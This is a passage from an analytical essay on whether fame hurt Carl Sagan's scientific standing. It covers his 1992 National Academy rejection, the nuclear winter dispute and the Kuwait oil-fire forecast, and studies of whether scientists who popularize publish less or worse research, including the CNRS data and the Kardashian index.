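It is less clear how much of the work was his own. Morrison says that almost all of Sagan's published papers were collaborations in which Sagan supplied ideas and rough calculations and usually left the details to others. If the average paper had three authors who contributed equally, Sagan's share of 300 papers would equal 100 solo papers, or about two and a half a year. The equal split is an assumption, but a voter who discounted joint work would have found Sagan's record much less impressive than its length suggests.

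James Pollack, another former student, was Sagan's co-author on much of the work on Venus and Mars. Morrison writes that most planetary scientists expected Pollack to enter the academy himself, and thinks this "may have also confused matters" in 1992. Pollack died in 1994, before anyone had formally proposed him. Perhaps some members felt that the credit belonged to Pollack. Sagan did not try to hide his co-authors' part, and most of his papers list someone else first.

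The view that fame took time away from Sagan's research has better support. Morrison writes in the memoir that in the 1980s Sagan put more and more energy into public education and had less time for research and teaching. In his earlier essay, he says that while Sagan was in Los Angeles making *Cosmos*, Cornell canceled his classes, and several graduate students who had come to work with him found other advisers. Later, at the yearly meeting of a team planning the cameras for the *Galileo* mission to Jupiter, Sagan announced that he could do no more for the project because he was busy saving the world from nuclear war.

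The memoir ends with a selection of Sagan's publications. Apart from books, it lists ten papers from the 1960s, eight from the 1970s, four from the 1980s and three from later. A friend chose them, and older papers have had longer to be recognized as important, so the decline may look steeper than it was. But it agrees with what Morrison says about Sagan's time. It also fits the milder half of the research claim, that Sagan did somewhat less research because of his popular work. It doesn't support the idea that he turned to the public because his research was weak, since his best work came first.

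It is debatable whether this should have counted against him. The academy was judging his whole career, and his model explaining the heat of Venus was as good in 1992 as it had been thirty years earlier. He had also helped to show that Venus was that hot, as an investigator on *Mariner 2*, the first spacecraft to reach another planet. His laboratory was still producing new work in the 1980s, when he and Bishun Khare made a dark red tar that reflects light much as the clouds of Saturn's moon Titan do.

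Morrison writes in his essay that most colleagues considered Sagan's record "adequate if not compelling". In another version of the account, which Gizmodo quotes, the phrase is "more than adequate". In both versions he cites Shermer, who compared Sagan's credentials with those of several well-known members of the academy and found that he ranked high on most measures. The only measure Morrison mentions is Sagan's 23 honorary degrees, but universities like to give these to famous people, so they can't show that his research would have been good enough without the fame.

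Morrison also argues that the academy gives considerable weight to public service, and to where nominees work and whom they know. Sagan had edited *Icarus*, the leading journal of planetary science, and had advised NASA for years. If such service counts, an adequate research record should have been enough. Cotton, by contrast, held that membership is for research and a separate medal is for service. As a member, Cotton was better placed to know the rules than Morrison, who was writing from outside. But Morrison may be right about how members behaved, and if so, the academy held Sagan to a stricter standard than others.

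### Exobiology, personality and politics

Early in Sagan's career, Morrison writes, many astronomers regarded the study of planets as barely respectable and exobiology as "beyond the pale". This opinion probably hurt Sagan at Harvard. It explains the academy's 1992 rejection less well, because by then spacecraft had visited every planet but Pluto, and Benford says that the academy's astronomers supported Sagan. Particle physicists may have kept the older opinion. *Newsweek* reported in 1977 that some of Sagan's colleagues questioned whether the search for extraterrestrial life was a science at all.

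Complaints about his personality were common. Morrison quotes *Time* magazine, which put Sagan on its cover in 1980 and reported that some colleagues thought him driven by ego. They also accused him of overstating his case, blurring fact and speculation, and failing to credit other scientists. The last charge is hard to reconcile with his habit of listing others first on his papers, but a television presenter who explains a field in an hour can't name everyone who worked on it. *Time* said the critics were probably a minority, but under the academy's rule a third of the voters was enough to reject him.

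In the 1980s Sagan campaigned against the Reagan administration's missile defense program and warned that smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war could chill the whole planet. Morrison writes that the dispute over this "nuclear winter" made him many enemies, and that by the end of the decade he was a controversial political figure. Nobody who has described the 1992 meeting says politics came up in the debate, but members who disliked Sagan's politics had the same reason as jealous ones to talk about his research instead.

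Both of these explanations are hard to separate from fame. Few physicists would have known or cared whether an obscure astronomer was vain, or what he thought about missile defense. Sagan's manner and opinions lost him votes in other fields because television and the press had made them known there.

### Samuel Huntington's defeat

The academy had used the same power against Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, in the 1980s. Huntington was president of the American Political Science Association, so his own field evidently respected him. Members voted him down two years in a row, and Mervis describes the campaign around the second vote as unusually visible and heated. His main opponent, the Yale mathematician Serge Lang, objected that Huntington used equations to make political opinions look scientific. Huntington had advised the US government during the Vietnam War, and some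 of his defenders suspected that the opposition was political.

Huntington popularized far less than Sagan, so a meeting can reject an eminent candidate for other reasons. This weakens the argument that Sagan's defeat must have been a punishment for *Cosmos*. But in both cases, if Benford is right about Sagan, specialists in the candidate's own field supported him and people from distant fields helped to defeat him. A mathematician usually has no opinion about the 59 other names on the list and lets them through. He votes against a candidate only if he has heard something about him that he disliked.

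This suggests that fame could have hurt Sagan even if nobody believed that famous scientists do bad research. If the academy had elected more than a thousand people in twenty years, some of them must have had merely adequate records. Colleagues in other fields had no reason to examine those records and never did. Sagan's opponents examined his because everyone knew who he was. His research may have been weaker than the average new member's but stronger than that of many whom nobody challenged.

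The best evidence that fame decided the result is therefore how rarely members challenge a nominee. A shared or slightly thin record can explain why some members voted against Sagan once the debate had begun, but it can't easily explain why they singled him out. Fame probably cost him the election, but it isn't clear from the surviving accounts how much of that was due to contempt for popularizers and how much to closer scrutiny or dislike of his politics.

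### The medal of 1994

Two years later the academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal for "communicating the wonder and importance of science". Sankaran, in *NAS Honors Sagan And 14 Other Science Achievers*, calls the medal the academy's highest honor and notes that it was the only one of its awards that year that carried no money. Peter Raven, who chaired the selection committee, called Sagan's ability to explain difficult ideas to millions of people "a magnificent achievement".

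Morrison thinks the medal may have been partial compensation for 1992. The academy's officers may have felt embarrassed, since newspapers and television had reported the vote widely and had mostly taken Sagan's side. But the medal doesn't show that his opponents had changed their minds, because a committee chose the winner, not the members at the annual meeting. Morrison writes in the memoir that the medal honored Sagan's research as well as his popular work, but the words Sankaran quotes mention only the popular work. A member who had voted against Sagan because he thought him a showman and no longer a scientist could have applauded the award without changing his opinion.

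## What the nuclear winter campaign did to Sagan's standing

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the Earth that could follow a nuclear war. Bombs exploding over cities start huge fires, and the heat carries soot upward. The soot absorbs sunlight but lets much of the ground's heat escape into space, so the land below turns dark and cold, even in summer. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but hardly any rain forms in the stratosphere, which begins roughly ten kilometers up, so soot that gets there can block the sun for years. Harvests could then fail in countries that took no part in the war.

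The idea of nuclear winter came partly from Sagan's own field. When the spacecraft *Mariner 9* reached Mars in 1971, a dust storm covered the planet, and Sagan and his colleagues saw that the dust warmed the upper air and chilled the ground. Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon then used the same reasoning to calculate how volcanic eruptions cool the Earth. In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out how much smoke a nuclear war would produce. Richard Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan, known as TTAPS after their initials, calculated how far the smoke would lower temperatures. Sagan was therefore working within his expertise on the climate science, though not on arms control.

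### The order of events in 1983

In April 1983 other scientists reviewed the group's results at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that was closed to the press. The journal *Science* accepted the paper, but Sagan did not wait for it to appear before publishing an article on October 30 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. The next day a conference opened in Washington, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. According to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, Sagan told the scientists and reporters there that he wished his news were "only a ghost story". *Science* printed the paper on December 23, together with one by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others on how the cold and dark would affect living things. Sagan's essay on the policy implications came out in the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal read by diplomats and officials.

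Writers disagree about how many people the *Parade* article reached. NTI's *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation* gives 10 million Americans, while the Independent Institute, a think tank critical of the theory, mentions a claimed readership of 50 million. The social scientist Brian Martin, who published a study of the dispute in 1988, puts the magazine's circulation at 30 million and estimates that the theory's supporters spent at least "many tens of thousands of dollars" on public relations.

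In his 1983 *Parade* article, reprinted as *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan described a war of 5,000 megatons, somewhat over a third of the explosive power in the American and Soviet arsenals. Away from the coasts, land temperatures would drop to minus 25 degrees Celsius and stay below freezing for months. A war of only 100 megatons would be almost as bad if every bomb fell on a city, because the threshold for nuclear winter was "very low". He thought human extinction was a real possibility. He also warned that his group might have left out something important and that the effects might be milder than calculated.

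### Publicity before publication

The harshest criticism from a specialist came from Kerry Emanuel, who wrote in *Nuclear winter* (*Nature*, 1986) that the research had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". Emanuel was a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who later became known for linking stronger hurricanes to global warming, so he did not dismiss environmental warnings by habit. He complained that the researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about the fires and their smoke, had used crude models of the atmosphere, and had published in the popular press before peer review.

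*Scientists on nuclear winter*, a letter published in the Christian Science Monitor in March 1986, replied to a column that made the last complaint in almost the same words. The letter cited an international review by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment. A draft of the review had been tested at a 1985 workshop that included scientists from American weapons laboratories. But a 1985 review can't show that Sagan was right to take his case to *Parade* in 1983.

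Sagan told *Parade*'s readers that more than 100 scientists had carefully scrutinized the results at the April meeting. The physicist Russell Seitz, the theory's most aggressive critic, questioned how friendly the scrutiny had been, and wrote that most participants he interviewed did not remember a cordial reception or a consensus. Still, the reviewers evidently did some good. According to Michael MacCracken, a climate modeler at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, the group's draft understated the density of the smoke by a factor of two, which the group corrected after receiving comments. The group also halved the size of its standard war, from 10,000 megatons to 5,000. Because the two changes canceled out, the predicted cold stayed the same.

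Emanuel's charge was therefore too strong if he meant that nobody had checked the work, but correct if he meant that specialists in general could not read the paper before millions of people heard its conclusions. A meteorologist who doubted the *Parade* article had to wait 54 days to look up the calculation in *Science*, which gave scientists who disapproved of celebrity a very clear example of what they feared.

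### The threshold

The 100-megaton case did the most to make Sagan's claim alarming. Martin points out that many readers thought it meant any war of that size would freeze the planet. The group had modeled 1,000 bombs exploding over cities of just the right size. A more realistic 100-megaton attack would burn relatively few cities and, according to the models of the late 1980s, probably cause little cooling.

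A sharp threshold is also hard to defend when so little is certain about the smoke. The amount of lasting soot depends on how much there is to burn, how much of it burns, how much soot each ton gives off, and how much of the soot rises high enough to last. If the highest reasonable value for each of these four factors is three times the lowest, the highest estimate of lasting soot is 81 times the lowest (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for \`nuclear winter' studies* (1986) found that the published estimates allowed either "comparatively minor effects on climate or massive effects".

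Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate modelers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, were the most damaging critics on this point because they had supported the nuclear winter idea early on. The TTAPS group had used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air over either land or ocean, with sunlight averaged over the year. Thompson and Schneider used a three-dimensional model, in which winds can carry warmth from the oceans over the continents, and found much milder cooling. In 1986 they wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the "global apocalyptic conclusions" of the original theory were now very improbable. They also rejected the idea of a sharp threshold and thought "nuclear autumn" was a better name.

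Thompson and Schneider did not think they had refuted the theory. When commentators treated "nuclear autumn" as a retraction, Schneider objected in a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*. Autumn temperatures in July could still ruin a harvest. The National Research Council, the research arm of the academy that voted against admitting Sagan in 1992, had reached a similar position in its 1985 report. Its committee thought that a major nuclear war might well chill much of the northern hemisphere, but that the uncertainties were too large for confident numbers. The academy's experts therefore took the danger seriously seven years before the vote, though they were more cautious than Sagan.

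### From a simple model to arms control

The organizers of the Washington conference had decided to exclude policy because they thought it would distract from the science. Martin quotes an exchange that shows how hard this was. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be committing suicide. Sagan said, "this is a policy area. I don't want to discuss it at length." When Nader pressed him, he answered that if Nation A made an effective attack on Nation B's missiles, it would have killed itself even if Nation B never fired back.

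In *Foreign Affairs* Sagan dropped this reserve and argued for cutting nuclear arsenals below the threshold. His argument depended heavily on the threshold itself, the part of the science his colleagues trusted least. If 100 megatons were enough to cause a nuclear winter, the superpowers would have had to destroy more than 99 percent of their explosive power to be safe, by his figures for the arsenals. Without a threshold, there is no particular number to aim for. Martin adds that even certainty about nuclear winter would not settle policy, because someone who trusts deterrence to keep working could accept the science and still oppose the cuts.

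Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and establish the Livermore laboratory, was the best-known opponent. According to Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, he called Sagan a "propagandizer". He did not deny that the climate might cool, but said that too much was uncertain for anyone to know. In *Nature* in 1984, he wrote that people who used speculation about the end of life on Earth to call for political action did not serve "the good reputation of science". Ross points out that weapons laboratories stood to gain from the Reagan administration's military buildup, so Teller was not a neutral judge. Morrison writes that Teller and Sagan clashed often, including in a debate before members of Congress. At a 1994 meeting on asteroid impacts, neither would share a platform with the other, and Teller refused even to consider a joint statement.

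Sagan's main reply concerned the burden of proof. With billions of lives at stake, he asked in *Parade*, was it more cautious to assume that the results would be better than calculated, or worse? His critics wanted the most likely outcome, while Sagan wanted people to know what might happen. Both are reasonable things to want from a scientist, but a reader who sees only "minus 25 degrees" may not notice whether it is the most likely outcome or only a possible one.

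Sagan's group replied less well to Seitz, who published a polemic in *The National Interest* in 1986. They dwelt on his lack of credentials, and Turco called him a "stock investment consultant", which seems to have been wrong. Seitz had quoted several eminent physicists as dismissing the theory, and Martin wrote to them to check. Freeman Dyson did not believe he had called it "an absolutely atrocious piece of science". Richard Feynman could not remember his remark. Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called it "humbug". Victor Weisskopf thought he might have called the science unreliable, but not "terrible", as Seitz had quoted him, and he still considered nuclear winter plausible but unproven. The replies are good evidence that some leading physicists doubted the work, though fewer held it in contempt than Seitz suggested.

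### The Kuwait forecast

Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait in January and February 1991. On the television program *Nightline* that January, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. He compared the possible effects to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, after which parts of Europe and North America had no proper summer. The physicist Fred Singer, who had also criticized the nuclear winter studies, appeared with him and predicted that rain would wash out the smoke within days.

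Singer's prediction was much more accurate. The sky over the Persian Gulf went dark at noon and local temperatures fell by several degrees, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests did not suffer. Sagan acknowledged the mistake in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

The failure did not refute nuclear winter, because hundreds of separate wells burning in a desert don't behave like a whole city on fire, which can create its own powerful updraft. Schiff's *Nuclear Winter Update* cites satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 that reached the stratosphere and kept rising. But Emanuel had drawn attention to this weakness in 1986, when he praised a new study of young smoke plumes by B. W. Golding and colleagues. They found that the air in the plumes could rise fast enough to form clouds, whose rain might remove much of the soot before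 it spread. Five years later Sagan made another forecast on television that depended on how high smoke would rise, and this time anyone could check it.

### How the theory has fared

In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, his history of the episode, Badash (2009) describes the theory's rise and fall and how politics under Reagan shaped its effect on policy and public opinion. Interest faded with the Cold War. Since 2007, several of the original researchers, including Toon, have revisited the subject with modern climate models and studied smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories have also revisited it, and they still tend to expect less smoke at high altitude than university researchers do.

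Congress asked the National Academies for an independent assessment, published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee set out four scenarios, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, but did no modeling of its own. It found that uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the effects on harvests, and that the fires and their smoke are among the least understood parts. It also noted that many older studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have.

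People on different sides found support in the committee's findings. Daniel (2025), in *Multi-Agency Cooperation Needed to Accurately Model Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that the committee considered the 1980s scenario outdated. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, took the committee to have confirmed that smoke in the stratosphere would cause a nuclear winter. The two readings are compatible, since the committee could reject the 1980s war scenario and still accept the physics. Ross thought the committee had avoided saying which studies were more credible, although scientists' views on the subject have long differed by where they work.

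Robock and colleagues estimate that if a regional war put five million tons of soot into the stratosphere, world production of the main grains and soybeans would fall by about 12 percent in the first year. They estimate that about six billion people would starve if a war between the United States and Russia put up 150 million tons and international trade in food stopped. They agree that how fires would behave in bombed cities is a key unknown. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

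Sagan's central claim is still a serious scientific position, but few researchers would now defend the threshold as he stated it. His record looked worse in 1992 than it does today, because Thompson and Schneider's milder results were the latest prominent revision, his forecast about the Kuwait oil fires had just failed, and the revival of nuclear winter research was 15 years away.

### The co-authors who stayed in the background

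Turco, Toon, Ackerman and Pollack put their names to the same model, threshold and 100-megaton case as Sagan. If scientists had objected mainly to the research, all five should have lost standing, whereas objections to the campaign should have hurt Sagan most.

The other four seem to have done well. Turco, the paper's first author, won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986 and became a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. The American Geophysical Union named a lectureship after him in 2018. Toon won several government science awards in the 1980s and the Roger Revelle Medal, a leading honor in atmospheric science, in 2011. Ackerman went on to a senior career in climate research. Pollack's colleagues expected him to enter the academy.

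The four scientists who wrote the nuclear winter paper with Sagan are the nearest thing to a control group in his case, but a poor one, because they differed from him in much besides the campaign. As far as anyone has reported, the academy's members never debated any of them at an annual meeting, so nobody knows whether they would have been elected. Some of them also spoke publicly about nuclear winter. Turco defended the theory in letters to the press and wrote a book about it with Sagan in 1990. Toon waited much longer. Robock's *Earth in Flames* (2025) announced a popular book on nuclear winter that he and Toon had written.

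The American Physical Society gave its Leo Szilard Award to Crutzen, Birks and all five TTAPS authors, including Sagan, so at least one committee of physicists did not hold the campaign against him. But the award is for physics in the public interest, and a physicist could have supported it while still thinking Sagan's research too thin for the academy.

Paul Ehrlich makes a better comparison than the co-authors, because he did campaign. He spoke at the Washington conference and was the lead author of the paper that raised the possibility of human extinction. He had been famous, and much criticized, for predicting disaster since *The Population Bomb* in 1968, and was a frequent guest on *The Tonight Show*. The academy elected him in 1985, so campaigning for nuclear winter evidently did not rule out membership. But Ehrlich was an evolutionary biologist, and Jared Diamond thought that field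 unusually tolerant of popularizers. Ehrlich was also elected before the theory's reputation had declined.

### What connects the dispute to the vote

Morrison thinks the dispute made Sagan enemies, but he reports the failed 1992 nomination separately and does not say the dispute caused it. The other evidence for a connection is circumstantial. The academy's members met in the spring of 1992, after workers had capped the last burning well in Kuwait in November 1991. Gregory Benford heard that much of the opposition to the nomination came from particle physicists, and physicists were prominent among those who doubted nuclear winter.

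Some members may well have remembered Kuwait when they heard that Sagan's research was deficient. If so, they were not necessarily punishing him for his politics. A member could have supported disarmament and still thought that a scientist who had twice been too sure about the effects of smoke should not join a body that advises the government. Others may have voted against him because they disliked his views on nuclear weapons, and used the overstatements as an excuse. Teller, a member of the academy since 1948, was entitled to vote, but it is unclear whether he attended the meeting.

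## Whether scientists who popularize publish less or worse research

Sagan seems to have done less research in the 1980s, when *Cosmos* and the nuclear winter campaign took up his time. Testing whether popular work usually has that effect requires data on the public activities and publications of many researchers. The CNRS in France already had records of its researchers' public activities, and in 2008 Jensen and colleagues matched them to publication records.

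### How the French study worked

CNRS researchers must list their public activities in an annual report. The organisation had about 11,000 researchers, and more than 90 percent filed on time each year. Jensen and colleagues started with the 8,750 who had filed all three reports for 2004 to 2006. They left out social scientists, because the citation database they used covers social science poorly, and high-energy physicists, because the CNRS had too few records of them. This left 6,900 researchers.

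The hard part was matching papers to researchers, because a search for "P. Jensen" also finds papers by other people with that name. The investigators estimated how common each name was, searched more narrowly for the common ones, and discarded records that looked wrong, such as those with an implausible number of papers a year. After inspecting several hundred records by hand, they were left with 3,659 researchers whose records they trusted.

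Researchers listed their own public activities, and nobody checked the lists. Jensen and colleagues thought that researchers were more likely to leave activities out than to exaggerate, since some feared that a committee would disapprove and others couldn't be bothered to list them. Careless omissions would make popularizers and other researchers look more alike. It would be worse if the best researchers also filled in forms most carefully, because they would then appear to popularize more than others even if they didn't.

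The study also leaves out social scientists, the most publicly active group. At CNRS, 73 percent of them had done some popularizing in the three years, compared with 47 percent of all researchers.

### What the popularizers published

Researchers who had popularized at least once published 2.38 papers a year, compared with an average of 2.28 for the whole sample. With thousands of researchers in the sample, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to one extra paper in ten years. The popularizers also had a higher annual h-index in each of the five fields.

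| Field | Researchers | Annual h-index, no popularizing | Annual h-index, some popularizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences | 669 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Life sciences | 1,275 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Engineering | 504 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Chemistry | 848 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Earth sciences and astrophysics | 363 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

In engineering and chemistry the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The largest gap is in the group that includes astronomy, Sagan's field. After 25 years the average popularizer there would have an h-index of about 19, and the average non-popularizer about 17. Seventy percent of the CNRS's astronomers had done some popularizing, so even if astronomers were among the least tolerant of popularizers, as Diamond thought, those who popularized can't all have been exceptional people willing to defy their colleagues.

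The investigators also tested the belief that popularizing is for people who aren't good enough for an academic career. Popularizing was about as common among the quarter of researchers with the lowest annual h-index (39 percent) as among the others (41 percent). Among the weakest researchers by number of papers published, 36 percent had popularized, against 43 percent of the others. Researchers with an annual h-index above 1 were the most likely to popularize, at 44 percent.

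This is good evidence against the claim that scientists turn to the public when their research is failing. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that popular work takes time from research, because it compares different scientists rather than the same scientist with and without popular work.

### Television and open days

The Sagan effect mainly concerns researchers who appear in the press and on television, and in the CNRS these researchers had the best records of all. Showing visitors around the laboratory once a year does not make a researcher famous, and few colleagues would object to it.

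| Activity | Annual h-index of those who did it | Annual h-index of those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Radio or television | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Public lectures | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| School talks | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Websites | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Open days | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The differences for school talks, websites and open days could be due to chance. Jensen and colleagues note that press and television work depends mostly on an invitation, while scientists volunteer for open days. Journalists look for well-known scientists, who usually became well known by doing good research. Only about 220 of the 3,659 scientists had been on radio or television, and most of them had presumably given only an interview or two, so these figures are a poor guide to what happens to someone with a television series.

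### The part played by rank

Jensen and colleagues then used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate effect of each of several characteristics on an outcome, in this case whether a researcher had popularized at all in the three years. The characteristics were sex, age, rank, subfield, h-index, and whether the researcher also taught or worked with industry. This time they used the plain h-index and included age to account for career length.

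Among CNRS researchers of the same age, rank and field, the h-index made no detectable difference to whether they had popularized. Senior researchers popularized more than junior ones, and within each rank, older researchers popularized less. When the investigators left rank out of the model, the h-index became a strong predictor of popularizing.

The likely explanation is that researchers with good records win promotion, and people in senior posts do more in public. The h-index then predicts popularizing mostly because it predicts seniority. A similar selection effect may have linked Sagan's fame to his colleagues' doubts, but this one makes popularizers look better instead of worse. Their higher scores therefore don't show that popularizing helps research, or even that it is harmless.

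But popularizers did have better records on average, so a colleague who assumes the opposite is wrong. Controlling for rank could have hidden a difference if popularizing helped or hurt promotion, but the same study found that it had hardly any effect.

The overall result also combines two opposite patterns. Among researchers of the same rank, those with a higher h-index were more likely to work with the press and less likely to take part in open days. The published coefficients imply that ten extra h-index points raised the odds of press work by about 45 percent and lowered the odds of helping at an open day by about 28 percent. Journalists seem to find the more accomplished researchers even within a rank.

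### Why better researchers might popularize more

Jensen and colleagues rejected the explanation that popularizers are close to retirement, since 48 percent of CNRS researchers under 30 had popularized, compared with 46 percent of those over 65. Diamond had conceded that popularizers tend to be older, because young scientists are afraid to do it and wait. In the French data, rank seems to matter more than age, though an ambitious junior researcher might still be waiting for promotion.

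The researchers found more support for the idea that journalists and institutions seek out elite scientists. This idea explains why a high h-index is associated with press work but not with open days.

Some people may also be more active than others, or better at promoting their work. About 20 percent of the sample had popularized, taught and worked with industry, compared with the 14 percent expected if the activities were unrelated. The activities may still compete for time, although Jensen and colleagues took the overlap as a sign that they don't. A very energetic researcher could do more of everything than her colleagues and still publish one paper fewer each year than she would without her radio interviews. CNRS researchers also have no teaching duties, so they can probably fit in popular work more easily than a lecturer with three courses can.

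Another explanation is the kind of work senior scientists do. The sociologist Terry Shinn, who studied a French physics laboratory for several years, noticed that junior staff spent most of their time on particular experiments while senior staff worked on how the results fitted into general theories. General questions are closer to what the public wants to hear about. A senior scientist also has a team that keeps working while she does media work. If her name is on the team's papers, her publication count may hardly fall even if she stops doing research herself. Sagan, who supplied ideas and left most of the details to collaborators, could have kept up a long publication list this way.

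Popularizing might also improve research by exposing scientists to new questions and contacts. The investigators doubted that this was the main cause but thought it might contribute, and they concluded that several of these explanations were probably at work together. Their data cover a single three-year period, so they can't show whether good research came before the publicity, as expected if journalists seek out good researchers, or whether research improved afterward, as expected if popularizing helps.

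### Other countries and newer studies

The French result came from the CNRS, whose staff are full-time researchers, but Bentley and Kyvik (2011), in *Academic staff and public communication*, found a similar pattern among university staff. They studied 13 countries, including Argentina, Germany, Malaysia, Norway and the United States, and counted the articles that each person had written for newspapers and magazines from 2005 to 2007. Only a minority had written any, and these people published more scientific work and held higher ranks than the rest. The link between popular and scientific publishing held in every country and academic field.

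The agreement between countries is impressive, because universities in Norway and Malaysia are unlikely to reward exactly the same things. But the survey shares the French study's main weakness. People who work longer hours will probably write more scientific papers and more newspaper articles, even if writing each newspaper article means they do somewhat less research.

Xuan Liang and seven co-authors studied 241 highly cited nanoscientists at elite institutions. According to Social Science Space's *Building Buzz Really Is a Good Career Move* (2014), scientists who talked to reporters, or whose work other people mentioned on Twitter, had a higher h-index, but those who blogged or dealt directly with non-scientists did not. This is close to the French pattern, since scientists need other people's interest to be quoted or mentioned but not to start a blog. The headline's claim about careers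 goes further than the evidence, since reporters may have called these scientists because they were eminent.

The largest and most recent of these studies, *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), matched scientists in a large publication database with Twitter accounts that mention scientific papers. Scientists who tweeted received more citations on average than others in the same field and cohort, regardless of how many followers they had. More than 75 percent of their tweets about papers concerned research from universities other than their own, so they were not mainly promoting themselves or their employers.

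The scientists with the most followers did not fall below their peers, which is evidence against the idea that famous scientists do worse research. But people who tweet about papers presumably read a lot of them, and many of their followers may be colleagues, so their tweeting is very different from presenting *Cosmos* to the public.

### The Kardashian index

In 2014 a genome scientist turned the suspicion of famous researchers into a formula. Hall (2014), in *The Kardashian index*, named it after Kim Kardashian, a television celebrity whom he considered famous for being famous. He took 40 scientists on Twitter and plotted their followers against their citations. If a scientist has C citations, his formula for the expected number of followers, F, is:

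F = 43.3 × C^0.32

The Kardashian index, or K-index, is a scientist's actual number of Twitter followers divided by the number expected from their citation count. Hall called anyone with an index above 5 a "Science Kardashian" and advised them to get off Twitter and write papers.

A scientist with 1,000 citations and 3,000 followers has an expected following of 43.3 × 1,000^0.32, or about 395, so her index is 7.6 and she counts as a Kardashian. A colleague with 10,000 citations and the same 3,000 followers has an expected following of about 825 and an index of 3.6, so he doesn't. Ten times as many citations only about doubles the expected following. The index is undefined for a new researcher with no citations, whose expected following is zero.

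Hall meant the paper as a joke with a point. He called his sample "randomish", left out people who had worked on the biggest genome papers because their citation counts were so high, and asked readers not to take the study as typical of his rigor. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Scientists, Social Media, and the Kardashians Collide* called it satirical but reported a heated debate among scientists.

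His data don't support the research claim. The exponent is positive, which means that scientists with more citations tended to have more followers. The index also can't show whether famous scientists do poor research, because it rises with fame regardless of the quality of the research. An astronomer with an outstanding 40,000 citations and a million followers would have an index of nearly 800. *A critical evaluation of science outreach via social media* calls the index counterproductive and argues that researchers should study scientists with large followings as examples of success instead of criticizing them.

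Hall made one serious point, about women. Of the 14 in his sample, 11 had fewer followers than the formula predicted and only one had far more. He thought the scientific community might be ignoring women, or that women might promote themselves less.

### The index in the COVID-19 dispute

Eight years later, John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, used the index in a dispute over COVID-19 policy. In the fall of 2020, one group of scientists had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for protecting people at high risk from COVID-19 and opposed lockdowns. Another group had signed the John Snow Memorandum, which said that such targeted protection might not be achievable. Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility*, compared the 47 original signatories of the declaration with the 34 of the memorandum to test the common view that the declaration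 represented a fringe.

He counted how many signatories in each group ranked among the most cited scientists, roughly the top 2 percent of their field, either over their career or in 2019. This was true of 21 of the declaration's 47 signatories (about 45 percent) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (about 44 percent). All 34 signatories of the memorandum had personal Twitter accounts, compared with 19 signatories of the declaration. Ten of the memorandum's signatories and three of the declaration's had more than 50,000 followers. He gave these 13 people K-indices between 363 and 2,569, and suggested that the memorandum's strong presence on Twitter had made it look like the dominant view.

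The K-indices look too high. By Hall's formula, a scientist with 10,000 citations and 50,000 followers has an index of 61, and would need about 300,000 followers to reach 363. Ioannidis says the most visible signatories included some of the most cited, so either those people had several hundred thousand followers each or some of his values are wrong. An index of 61 would still be twelve times Hall's threshold. But Twitter had grown a great deal since 2014 and the pandemic had multiplied scientists' followings, as Ioannidis acknowledged, so a threshold of 5 was no longer very informative.

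David Gorski, a surgeon who blogs as Orac, had criticized an earlier paper by Ioannidis and two co-authors on the citations of scientists who often appeared in the media during the pandemic. In *WTF happened to John Ioannidis revisited* (2021), he wrote that the paper's unstated assumptions showed the Sagan effect was still strong in medicine. When the paper on the signatories came out, Orac (2022) objected that Ioannidis had treated a satirical index as a real one.

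The statistician Andrew Gelman at first thought that Ioannidis was also being satirical, using a silly number to show that all measures of eminence are silly. In a postscript to *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* (2022), he said his readers had persuaded him that it was not just satire. He also found a more basic fault. Ioannidis had set out to learn whether most experts rejected the declaration but had measured only how eminent its signatories were, and the citations of 47 people can't show what thousands of others think.

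The comparison is more useful for judging whether scientists with large public followings do weaker research, which Ioannidis wasn't asking. If they did, the memorandum's signatories, who had the larger followings, should have had clearly worse records than the declaration's, but the two groups had almost equal shares of highly cited scientists. Counting only career-long citations, 43 percent of the declaration's signatories were highly cited, against 32 percent of the memorandum's, but in groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The groups also came from partly different fields.

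### Does publicity itself raise citations?

All these comparisons rely on citations, which publicity might increase. If it does, the studies so far have been too kind to popularizers.

Several studies have found that papers in the news receive more citations on average, and *A scientometric-inspired framework to analyze EurekAlert! press releases* (2023) lists five, from 1991 to 2020. But journalists try to choose important papers, which other scientists also cite more, so papers in the news would receive more citations even if the coverage had no effect.

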